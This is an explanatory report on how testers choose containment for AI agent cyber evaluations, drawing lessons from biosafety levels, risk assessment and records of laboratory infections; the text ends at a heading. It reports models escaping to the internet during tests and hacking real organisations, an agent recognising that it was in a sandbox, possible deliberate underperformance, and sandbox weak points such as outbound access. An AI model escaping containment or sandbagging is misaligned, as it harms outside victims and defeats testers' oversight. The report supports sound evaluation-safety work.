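# Choosing Containment Levels for AI Agent Evaluations When Capability Is Uncertain

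## Why is it hard to choose containment for an untested AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. AI companies and government institutes test agents before release, partly to learn whether they could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. In these tests, called agent evaluations, testers give the agent tasks in a prepared environment and measure what it can do or tends to do. Some tasks are dangerous by design, so the testers put barriers around the environment, monitor the agent and set rules for how their staff work. A containment level is a defined set of these barriers, monitoring and rules.

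The right containment level depends on what the agent can do. A model that struggles to write a working script needs very little containment, while one that can find unknown flaws in network software needs a lot. But testers must choose the level before the evaluation has measured the agent's capabilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what the model is capable of. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that operators of a released model are better placed, since they can base their controls on evidence from earlier tests. After a new round of training, that evidence is out of date, and the existing controls may be too weak.

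Testers know how earlier models performed and can start with small tests, but OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra illustrates the limits of this evidence. The company had rated its previous models below "Critical", the top tier of its scale for cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary evaluations of Astra, OpenAI could not rule that level out. It therefore had to choose containment for those evaluations before it had the results showing that Astra might need the strictest containment.

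### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

The simplest cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network, give the agent a fictional scenario and leave it to find its own way in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began with public challenges of this kind. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved on because the challenges lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks that an agent has to work through machine by machine.

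AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the agent to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose was to test whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path by itself in a network that experts had tried to make secure.

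AISI tested three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had access to for four days in November 2026. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra twelve runs.

During a run, the agent's commands execute in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while the model itself usually runs elsewhere. In the arrangement that AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes, the model requests a command, and a program outside the sandbox receives the request and sends the command in. The sandbox therefore has to contain the commands and anything they start. The weak point is often outbound access, meaning any route, direct or through another service, by which the sandbox can reach outside systems. Some access may remain after testers switch off the internet, for example if the sandbox gets its software through an intermediate server.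 Tools can also provide such access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper, argues that once a model has memory, tools, credentials and somewhere to execute code, all of these are part of the security boundary. Giving an agent a new tool therefore changes its containment, even if nobody records the change.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the internet was off throughout the Zero Energy runs. AISI made one set-up mistake, a misconfiguration that gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The mistake was confined to the range and harmed nobody, but it happened in an environment that specialists had spent months securing. That is a reason not to trust any test environment's written specification without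 checking it.

Each run was scored only on whether the agent solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all eleven runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. AISI had built the range and tested the earlier models, so few people were better placed to make that forecast. If it had set containment by what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, it would have prepared for a much weaker attacker than either Astra model.

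*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI's summary of the results, states that AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Released models come with filters that refuse or block requests for help with hacking, and with monitors that flag misuse. If testers leave these on, a dangerous model may score low only because the filters work, and filters can fail. Reducing the safeguards lets testers measure what the model itself can do. Testers vary in how much they remove. Anthropic describes cyber evaluations in which it left off the filters and monitors but kept the model's own safety training, and it sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training too. In either case, testers must rely on the sandbox and the people watching it to prevent harm that the filters would otherwise have blocked. Anthropic says such tests are safe only if the containment is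 adequate. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) lists reduced safeguards as one sign of higher-risk testing, and cautions against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk.

### What the testers are trying to measure

Zero Energy measured capability, which is what a model can do with good prompts, the right equipment and enough computing effort. Propensity is how often, in a given setting, a model does something it is capable of. A model might be able to break out of its sandbox but almost never try. Relying on a good record of behaviour instead of strong containment may be reasonable for an agent that sorts invoices, but it is much less so in a cyber evaluation, where the task itself is an instruction to attack. Lu notes that testers often tell an agent what outcome to reach and leave the method open. If the intended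 route fails, an agent with no hostile goal may still persist with its assigned one by planning again, trying another tool or looking elsewhere, and a system outside the test may become useful to it.

Autonomy is how long and how freely an agent acts without human approval, and with what tools and access. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described agents as systems that make longer-term plans and operate semi-autonomously. The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than fifteen hours without human help. Two equally capable agents can need different containment if one stops for approval at every command and the other runs overnight without it.

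Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full capability, and it makes a large difference to scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how performance rises with the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that testers allow. On a set of hard mathematics problems, going from the usual one million tokens per attempt to ten million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied a lot between models. For cyber capability, the paper used AISI's results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with five attempts per challenge and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they hit the limit, meaning that their gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent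 to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

So even a generous evaluation may end before the model reaches its limit, which makes the score a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI asks readers to treat the Zero Energy results the same way, as "a floor, not a ceiling". More tokens, better tools and a longer run make the measurement more accurate, but they also give the agent more chances to escape. The best-designed capability test therefore needs the strongest containment, and a level that was adequate for a short trial run may be inadequate for the full evaluation of the same model.

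### Too little containment, and too much

Testers can choose too little containment or too much. With too little, the agent can do harm outside the test. In 2026, models from at least three companies reached the open internet during evaluations and broke into the systems of real organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

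The first drawback of too much containment is the money and time it takes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that, after an incident in its own testing, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to tighten internet access, add real-time monitoring and rethink how it designs the tests. Several teams worked on this, and AISI could resume most of its evaluation activity only at the start of October, about two months later. The work was clearly worth doing, but an institute can't find out what new models can do while its testing is paused, and a smaller organisation might never have resumed.

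Heavy containment can also make an evaluation's result wrong by hiding the capability that the testers are looking for. Cutting the internet deprives the agent of tools that a real attacker would download. This is why AISI had given its agents live access; its *Incident Report* refers to "deliberately permissive conditions", and OpenAI (2026) likewise explains that the access let agents find tools and work more as a human attacker would. Requiring human approval for many actions slows a long run and changes what it measures. An obviously artificial environment may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In one experiment by AISI, an agent worked out from its surroundings that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, and might even underperform on purpose.

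People who do this work disagree about whether too much containment or too little is the worse error. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing firm Irregular, told Insurance Journal that properly benchmarking a model means bringing it as close as possible to the real threat scenario, and he has suggested that certain models may need controlled internet access. He knows the danger, since Irregular's own misconfigurations were behind some of the 2026 incidents. But experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the most capable models, and that testing may have to move into fully isolated environments.

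Two models solved the Zero Energy range without internet access, so a sealed test can reveal a very high level of capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and downloaded tools might also have helped. Passing a sealed test is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one, which makes it hard to use sealed tests to show that a model is safe.

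Both errors, too little containment and too much, can go unnoticed. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told Insurance Journal that escaped models may have victims nobody knows about. Too much containment can produce a falsely low score, which is even harder to catch because it looks the same as a weak model's score. The developer may then release the model with lighter safeguards, and the next team to test it may use the score to justify a lower containment level.

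### A field with a similar problem

Microbiologists have faced this kind of choice for decades. When a laboratory receives a sample from a patient with an unexplained illness, the staff must open the tube to learn what is in it, but they have to choose their precautions first. Biosafety, the practice that developed around such work, has formal procedures for assigning containment to a poorly understood pathogen and a long record of accidents to check them against.

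Its basic scale has four biosafety levels (BSL), each adding precautions to the one below. BSL-1 is for well-known microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Staff work at an open bench, wear basic protective clothing and wash their hands. BSL-2 is for pathogens of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts entry, and staff use a ventilated safety cabinet for any step that could release droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for pathogens, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Staff handle the open pathogen only in cabinets or similar enclosures, air flows inward from the corridor, and two sets of doors separate the laboratory from the rest of the building. BSL-4 is for pathogens, such as Marburg virus, that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Staff work in a separate building or an isolated zone,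 and either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the pathogen through the gloves of a sealed cabinet. The level depends on both the pathogen and the procedure. For example, growing tuberculosis bacteria in culture can require BSL-3, while some simpler tests on a patient's sample need only BSL-2.

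## How do biosafety rules assign a level to a poorly understood pathogen?

A laboratory choosing a biosafety level starts with the pathogen's risk group, which reflects the disease the pathogen causes and the treatments available. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses four groups. Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Groups 3 and 4 both contain pathogens that cause serious or lethal disease, but a vaccine or treatment may exist for a group 3 pathogen and usually does not for one in group 4. The World Health Organization (WHO) used similar groups in its older manuals, and also considered how easily a disease spreads between people.

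An organism's risk group stays the same whatever anyone does with it, but the biosafety level depends on both the organism and the procedure, as it does for tuberculosis bacteria and for *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes the tropical disease melioidosis. For *B. pseudomallei*, the standard US manual recommends BSL-3 for most handling of contaminated samples but BSL-2 for starting cultures from a patient's specimen, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Laboratories can also mix levels. For some strains of *Chlamydia psittaci*, a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices may be enough.

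This division helps a lot when the pathogen is poorly understood. A laboratory may have to guess the risk group, but it still knows what it plans to do with the sample, such as whether it will kill the organism in the first ten minutes or grow litres of it.

### The CDC/NIH risk assessment

NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. In the foreword, they describe it as advisory and name its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", since no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. The assessment has six steps.

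The laboratory first identifies what makes the organism dangerous, before considering precautions. It asks how readily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is and whether vaccines or treatments exist. It also considers the route of infection, the dose needed and how long the organism survives outside a host. The chapter *Biological Risk Assessment* in the manual's previous edition gives the example of *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. Inhaling about ten particles is enough to infect someone, and the organism is hardy enough to remain dangerous in the air, which explains why it has caused multiple laboratory infections.

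CDC and NIH warned in the same chapter that a lack of reported laboratory infections does not make a pathogen low-risk. An experiment in which infected animals fail to infect their cagemates does not show low risk either. *Coxiella burnetii* and *Francisella tularensis* rarely spread that way, yet both have infected many laboratory workers. An AI model's failure in a sealed cyber evaluation is weak evidence of low risk for much the same reason.

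Step two covers the hazards of the procedure. Anything that puts energy into a liquid full of microbes can throw fine droplets into the air, including ordinary tasks such as pipetting, blending and spinning samples in a centrifuge. The amount released also depends on technique. In experiments with a device that breaks cells apart with sound waves, careless operation with maximum aeration produced about 200 times as much aerosol as careful operation.

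In step three, the laboratory chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches that staff set an initial level based on the organism's hazards and a final level after considering the procedure.

Step four is a review of the chosen safeguards. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to do this with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee, and adds that regulators or funders may require it. In step five, the laboratory checks that staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works. In step six, it revisits the whole assessment regularly and changes it if necessary.

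When there isn't enough information for step one, the previous edition says it is prudent to "consider the need for additional safeguards" until more data arrive. ABSA International found that the newer edition's risk assessment section covers similar ground in more detail. The previous edition's advice doesn't specify which safeguards to add or how many, and a laboratory could follow it faithfully without going up a level.

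The rule is much firmer for organisms that resemble the most dangerous known pathogens. A relative of a BSL-4 pathogen also requires BSL-4 if its risk of transmission is unknown. A team that discovers a new virus closely related to Marburg virus therefore starts at BSL-4, the highest level, and moves down only when it has evidence. Uncertainty is enough to require the highest level in this case because the most likely comparison is to a pathogen that is so dangerous.

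CDC and NIH considered underestimating a risk the more dangerous error, but they did not recommend starting every pathogen at the highest containment level. They pointed out that excessive safeguards cost money and may add little safety, and they warned that "unnecessary burden may result in circumvention of required safeguards". Staff who think a tedious rule is pointless may start skipping steps, including some that matter, so too much containment can make a laboratory less safe.

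### WHO's alternative to fixed levels

WHO went further than the US manual and stopped organising its advice around the four levels. Risk depends on the procedure and the staff's competence as well as the pathogen, but WHO explained in the foreword to the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) that the old classification had led people to think a pathogen's risk group corresponded directly to a laboratory's biosafety level.

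Under the new method, assessors first judge how likely it is that someone will be exposed to the pathogen or that it will escape from the laboratory, and how bad the consequences would be. The likelihood depends mostly on the work and its surroundings. Needles, aerosols, poorly trained staff and an unreliable power supply all raise it. The consequences depend on factors such as the disease's severity, the available treatments and how many people nearby are susceptible. A low infectious dose makes an exposure more serious but no more likely. Large volumes and high concentrations increase both the likelihood and the severity.

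WHO grades likelihood as unlikely, possible or likely, and consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. A matrix combines the two into an initial risk, from very low to very high. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, adds precautions until the remaining risk is below that limit, and should not go ahead if precautions can't reduce the risk enough.

The precautions come in three tiers. Core requirements are the basic good practices that apply to all work, and WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. Heightened control measures, such as a safety cabinet for a procedure that produces aerosols, are added to address a specific hazard. Maximum containment measures are for very high risks, including work with globally eradicated pathogens. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety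 Manual*, heightened measures cover the subject matter of BSL-2 and BSL-3 on the old scale, and maximum containment covers that of BSL-4.

All but the last of WHO's worked examples involve a pathogen that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment.

| Work | Likelihood / consequence | Initial risk | Precautions | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic test (PCR) on an inactivated sputum sample | Unlikely / negligible | Very low | Core | Very low |
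| Preparing a sputum smear for the microscope | Unlikely / moderate | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing bacteria on solid media to test antibiotics | Possible / moderate | Medium | Heightened, e.g. respiratory protection | Low |
| Small liquid cultures (under 50 mL) to characterise strains | Likely / moderate | High | Heightened, e.g. safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Large cultures (over 10 L) for an animal study | Possible / severe | High | Heightened, e.g. cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
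| The same kinds of work with a globally eradicated pathogen | Likely / severe | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

A single species could fit most of the rows in the table, with an initial risk anywhere from very low to high. Assigning every risk group a fixed containment level would therefore give too much protection at the top of the table or too little further down.

WHO also had practical reasons to stop tying biosafety level to risk group. PCR, which copies and detects genetic material, had replaced much of the culturing that once made diagnosis dangerous. When it announced the new manual, WHO (2021) argued that dropping this "conventional equation" would let laboratories use limited resources better. For example, a clinic that tests only inactivated samples has little reason to pay for a containment suite.

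A local risk assessment is somewhat less clear than a fixed biosafety level. An inspector can check a BSL-3 laboratory against a list of features, but the quality of a risk assessment depends on the people who made it. WHO itself lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of laboratory exposures. The matrix also doesn't help much with a truly unknown organism, since nobody can say whether to rate the consequences as moderate or severe.

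### Specimens nobody has identified

When too little is known for a full assessment, as with samples collected during an outbreak investigation, WHO recommends caution, with staff handling all the material as potentially infectious. It also suggests asking beforehand for the patient's medical details, what investigators know about the outbreak (including how severe the illness is and how it seems to spread), and where the specimen came from. This information can narrow the possibilities even if it doesn't identify the pathogen. For example, a laboratory can know before opening the tube that a sample from a feverish patient who has just left an area with an Ebola outbreak needs different handling from most other samples. In an outbreak of unexplained disease, WHO or national authorities may also issue temporary handling rules.

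Hospital laboratories face a milder version of this uncertainty every day. They can't tell by looking which blood samples carry HIV or hepatitis, so they take modest precautions with every sample as if it might. Staff therefore don't have to guess which samples are infected.

The risk may increase once the laboratory thinks it has identified the pathogen, because misidentifying a dangerous organism as harmless gives staff an apparently good reason to relax their precautions. Many laboratories identify bacteria with an automated instrument that measures their proteins and searches for a match. ABSA International notes that the sixth edition of the US manual now warns that these systems may misidentify several dangerous bacteria, including those that cause anthrax and brucellosis. The entry on *Brucella* also mentions laboratory infections that followed mishandling and misclassification.

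A sample can also contain a pathogen nobody thought to look for. The BMBL chapter from CDC and NIH describes a case in which laboratory workers handled mice that had been given a tumour cell line. The cells were infected with a virus that nobody knew about, and several workers caught it. Precautions chosen for the tumour cells alone would not account for the virus.

### SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was an unusually public test of these rules. Its genome, which scientists in China published in January 2020, showed that it was closely related to the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. US guidance already required BSL-3 for growing the SARS virus, so that guidance was a sensible starting point. Much else was unknown, including what share of infected people would die, how small a dose could infect someone, how far the virus travelled through the air and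 how often people without symptoms passed it on. There was no vaccine or proven treatment.

CDC and WHO both issued interim laboratory guidance within weeks, and both set containment levels by procedure. Laboratories could do routine diagnostic testing at BSL-2, such as extracting genetic material from a patient's swab and testing it by PCR, with a safety cabinet for steps that might release droplets while the virus was still live. They could also examine chemically treated tissue at BSL-2, on the assumption that the treatment had killed the virus, although such treatment has failed in other laboratories. Growing the virus in cell culture and the first studies of the cultured virus required BSL-3.

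Biosafety rules can assign different levels to testing swabs and culturing a virus even when its fatality rate is unknown. A swab contains only the virus that the patient shed, and the test inactivates it early on. Culture multiplies the virus, so a spill exposes people to far more of it. By WHO's reasoning, a larger exposure is more likely to infect someone and to make them seriously ill.

Requiring BSL-3 for all work with the virus would have slowed testing when health authorities needed it most, because most hospitals don't have a BSL-3 laboratory. Allowing all of it at BSL-2 would have let many ordinary laboratories grow a poorly understood virus.

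Diagnostic work later moved to even lower containment levels. By January 2021, WHO was citing COVID-19 as a good example of its new approach, because people were doing rapid tests outside laboratories while virus isolation still took place under heightened control measures. Vaccines, available from December 2020, made a laboratory infection less likely to be severe, but US guidance still kept virus culture at BSL-3.

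It is harder to say how well the split protected laboratory staff, because there's often no way to tell whether a technician who falls ill during a pandemic caught the virus at work or elsewhere.

### Modified organisms and weakened strains

When researchers modify a pathogen, they create an organism with no track record. The relevant US rules are the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which are binding on institutions that receive NIH support for such research. Researchers start with the risk group of the parent, the original organism. They then consider what the change might do, such as make the organism more harmful or help it resist treatment, and raise or lower the containment accordingly. If an organism combines genetic material from several sources and has no obvious parent, the Guidelines suggest looking first at the highest risk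 group among those sources, and then at what the combined sequences might do.

Some universities start the assessment with a pessimistic assumption. George Washington University's *Assessing & Controlling Biological Material Risks* tells researchers to identify the worst thing that could go wrong, and to consider the parent organism's risk group if that organism could be present in the material.

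The parent organism's risk is a useful first estimate of an engineered organism's risk, but it can mislead. CDC and NIH reported in the BMBL chapter that several research teams saw unexpected increases in virulence in organisms they had engineered. In the best-known case, in 2001, Australian scientists modified the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The new virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. CDC and NIH concluded that risk assessment has to continue for as long as the research does.

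Attenuated strains have lost some of their ability to cause disease. The Guidelines allow a lower containment level than the parent strain's for certain attenuated strains and for strains that have demonstrably and irreversibly lost known virulence factors. The loss must be irreversible because a strain one mutation away from its parent may regain its virulence. The yellow fever virus is in risk group 3, but its attenuated vaccine strain, 17D, is in group 2. Doctors have given hundreds of millions of doses of 17D since the 1930s, and very few other attenuated strains will ever have that much evidence of safety.

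For a less familiar strain, researchers have to justify lower containment. Under a draft NIH policy from August 2026, published as a *Request for Comment* (2026), a request to NIH for lower containment should include a description of the organism and the exact modifications, the materials and types of experiment, and the biosafety committee's own risk assessment with a proposed level for each operation. The committee must also supply evidence, such as published results or the investigators' own data, showing that the organism is weaker or has lost a function.

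Biosafety rules deliberately require more evidence to lower containment than to raise it. A laboratory can add precautions because somebody is worried, but to remove them it needs data about that particular strain and, under the current Guidelines, NIH's approval. This makes some research slower and more expensive than necessary, since many attenuated strains are probably as harmless as their makers believe, but it prevents a laboratory from removing precautions just because a researcher is confident.

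### Who makes the decision

The principal investigator, who leads the project, normally makes the first assessment and proposes a level. Investigators know the experiment best, but they also want it to go ahead. The biosafety officer, who oversees the institution's safety programme, advises on the assessment and checks it. For research under the NIH Guidelines, the institutional biosafety committee then reviews the proposed work and sets the containment level.

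These committees have at least five members, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Members may not take part in approving a project they are involved in, except to provide information. The draft NIH policy would make the biosafety officer a voting member at any institution that does BSL-3 or BSL-4 work. Each committee must make its own assessment of the required level, and look at the facilities and staff training as well as the organism.

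These rules apply to research. A hospital laboratory can't convene a committee for every unidentified specimen, so its managers set default precautions in advance and its staff decide when a sample needs stricter ones.

NIH is revising the system through a "Biosafety Modernization Initiative" that it announced in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). It released the draft policy on 19 August 2026, with comments open until 19 October. In slides from June, NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final version in the autumn. The draft gives institutions six months after publication to comply, so the existing Guidelines, including their method for assigning levels, will apply until at least spring 2027. Other requirements have already changed. Committees have had to publish their meeting minutes since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The government has also prohibited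 "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH has paused projects that may fall into that category, instead of raising their containment level, while it works out the details.

The draft policy would substantially change the rules for poorly understood pathogens. The Guidelines currently cover genetically modified material, so an institution studying a newly discovered natural virus can consult the advisory US manual but has no equivalent NIH requirement to follow. The draft would cover natural pathogens too. If a pathogen is emerging, novel or able to pass from animals to humans, and the manual assigns it no risk group or containment level, the committee would have to ask NIH to set the minimum containment level. It could not approve the research until NIH had done so.

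Such a rule would take the hardest decisions away from the institutions that want to do the research, and would make universities less likely to choose different levels for the same new virus. It would probably also delay research. University laboratories hoping to grow SARS-CoV-2 in January 2020, for example, would have had to wait for NIH at a time when weeks mattered.

Under its proposed rules, NIH would give up some control over containment for better-understood organisms. Committees could lower containment for risk group 2 pathogens themselves (NIH, 2026). NIH would still decide the first request to lower containment for any pathogen in risk group 3 or 4, but a committee could approve lower containment that NIH had already accepted for that pathogen. One committee member or a small group could approve some low-risk work without a full meeting. NIH has also asked for comments on whether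 risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for modified organisms.

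## What do records of laboratory infections show?

Records of laboratory-acquired infections can help anyone borrowing containment rules from biosafety judge whether those rules work. Such infections are ones that people catch through laboratory work, whether or not anyone noticed an accident. Researchers and governments have collected thousands of cases since the 1940s. Most of them counted the people who fell ill but not everyone at risk, so their records are a better guide to how infections happen than to how often they happen.

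### Who has counted infections

In 1950, the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike sent a questionnaire to about 5,000 US laboratories, asking about unreported infections. Slightly more than half replied. The results, published in 1951, included 69 pathogens and 39 deaths, according to *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023). Pike kept adding cases from the US and abroad. In his 1976 summary, research laboratories accounted for 59% of the infections and clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, for 17%.

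Later reviewers worked mostly from published case reports. A review of 475 publications from 1979 to 2015 found that clinical laboratories accounted for 42% of symptomatic infections, overtaking research laboratories. This may be because hospitals have become better at noticing when their staff fall ill. But the reviewers also noted that clinical staff handle organisms before anyone has identified them, and may not use enough containment at that stage.

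Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and online reports for infections and for accidental escapes of pathogens from containment. They found 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. Eight people in their infection reports died.

Some governments require laboratories to report certain accidents and infections. US laboratories must report any release of a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as severe threats to health. Henkel, Miller and Weyant analysed these reports for CDC in 2012. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, they covered 639 releases, of which 11 involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report every exposure to a pathogen in risk group 2 or above, even if nobody becomes ill. Its latest annual report, *Surveillance of laboratory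 exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), describes 71 confirmed incidents that affected 132 people.

| Record | Source of the cases | Period | Infections | Measure of people or work at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sulkin and Pike | Questionnaire to US laboratories | About 1930–1950 | 1,342 | None |
| Pike | Surveys and reports, US and abroad | 1930–1975 | 3,921 | None |
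| Later literature review | 475 publications | 1979–2015 | About 2,380 with symptoms, 854 without | None |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 94 published and online reports | 2000–2021 | 309 | None |
| US select-agent programme | Mandatory reports | 2004–2010 | 11 | 10,639 people with approved access (2010) |
| Canadian surveillance | Mandatory reports | 2024 | 1 confirmed, 2 suspected | 1,052 active licences |

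Literature reviews' totals depend heavily on how people search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections in 250 reports for 2000 to 2024, more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues had found for a period about three years shorter. The extra three years are unlikely to explain so large a gap. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of more serious events, concludes that the earlier lists are all incomplete, partly because they draw on case studies that rely on people reporting their own accidents.

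### Infections with no recognised accident

Only 16% of the infections in Sulkin and Pike's survey followed a documented accident. By 1976 the share in Pike's larger collection was still below 20%. In most of the other cases, people knew only that the infected person had worked with the pathogen or been near it. Many of those infected had probably inhaled droplets that nobody saw.

The newer figures look very different. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3% of infections to procedural errors, 7.4% to needle injuries and 7.1% to spills. Splashes, broken vials and a bite accounted for another 3%. The cause was unknown in 9.1% of cases and not reported in another 4.2%.

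Blacksell and colleagues counted any identified or suspected breach of procedure as a procedural error, including poor handwashing and the wrong choice of protective equipment. An investigator can suspect poor handwashing weeks later, even if nobody noticed anything at the time, so their count does not show that laboratories now notice most of their accidents.

A single bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, also caused 154 of the 309 infections in their data, and 109 of those belonged to one US outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 states. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 150 of the 154 to procedural errors. Without these 154 infections, the share attributed to procedural errors falls to about 41%, and the share with an unknown or unstated cause rises from 13% to 24%. A national network that monitors food poisoning detected the outbreak, and without that network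 many of the cases might have been mistaken for ordinary stomach upsets.

Canada's data allow a more useful comparison, because they include exposed people who stayed well. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection, or a blood test that showed one. The route of exposure was unknown for 30.6% of those 36 people, compared with 9.9% of the others.

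Inhalation accounted for 64% of the exposures that did not lead to infection but only 17% of those that did. Ingestion showed the opposite pattern, with seven infections among the 12 people exposed that way. This probably reflects how exposures are noticed and reported more than a difference in danger between the two routes. Staff report a possible inhalation as soon as they realise what was growing on an open bench, but they do not know they have swallowed a pathogen until they fall ill.

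The timing of treatment fits this explanation. Among the infected people, 36% had drug treatment more than a week after the exposure, compared with 5% of the others. The infected people were also less likely to have had preventive treatment in the first week (11% against 30%), although some of that difference may be because preventive treatment works.

A laboratory's list of accidents and its list of infections can largely cover different events. If it chooses precautions based only on the accidents that staff noticed, it will miss some of the ways people become infected.

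The causes that laboratories report also depend on the form they fill in. In March 2018, the Canadian system added specific examples of "human factors", such as deviating from a procedure or a manager allowing too little time to do a job safely. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) show in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* that laboratories cited human factors 13 times in 2017 and 53 times in 2018. Reported incidents also rose, from 42 to 93, but human factors still grew from 13% to 22% of all cited causes. The new examples presumably explain some of that growth, since staff are unlikely to have become that much more careless in a year. In 2024, laboratories cited human factors in 62% of incidents and problems with written procedures in 38%, and many incidents had several causes.

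### The missing denominator

An infection rate is the number of infections divided by the amount of risky work, measured in workers, laboratory hours or procedures. Counts alone make a busy laboratory look more dangerous than a quiet one, even if its staff are just as careful.

In Spanish data on brucellosis, the attack rate was 6.4% in laboratories that isolated *Brucella* fewer than five times a year and 46% in those that isolated it more than 20 times a year. A regulator who compared infection counts without considering workload might blame the second group's containment, when its staff had simply handled the bacterium far more often.

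The number of infections is also uncertain. Workers may not report infections because they fear punishment or embarrassment, and an infection that is also common outside the laboratory is hard to trace to it. In one early survey of 102 laboratories, researchers found 426 infections, but 73 of the laboratories kept no written record of infections and 92 kept no written record of accidents.

Under-reporting makes a clean record hard to interpret. A US government review of the select-agent programme raised the concern that institutions reporting no incidents for years might be failing to report them, and might pose more risk than those that report regularly. In *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*, the biosafety specialist Joseph Kanabrocki told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP that separating occupational exposures from thefts and losses could encourage a culture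 of reporting.

Mandatory reporting helps, but Canada still cannot calculate exposure rates per worker or per hour worked, because the government does not collect workforce sizes or working hours. Rates are instead given per licence, and a licence may cover a handful of people or a large hospital laboratory. In 2024 there were 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference was not statistically significant, and Tran and colleagues think growing familiarity with the reporting system may have contributed to it.

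### Working out a rate

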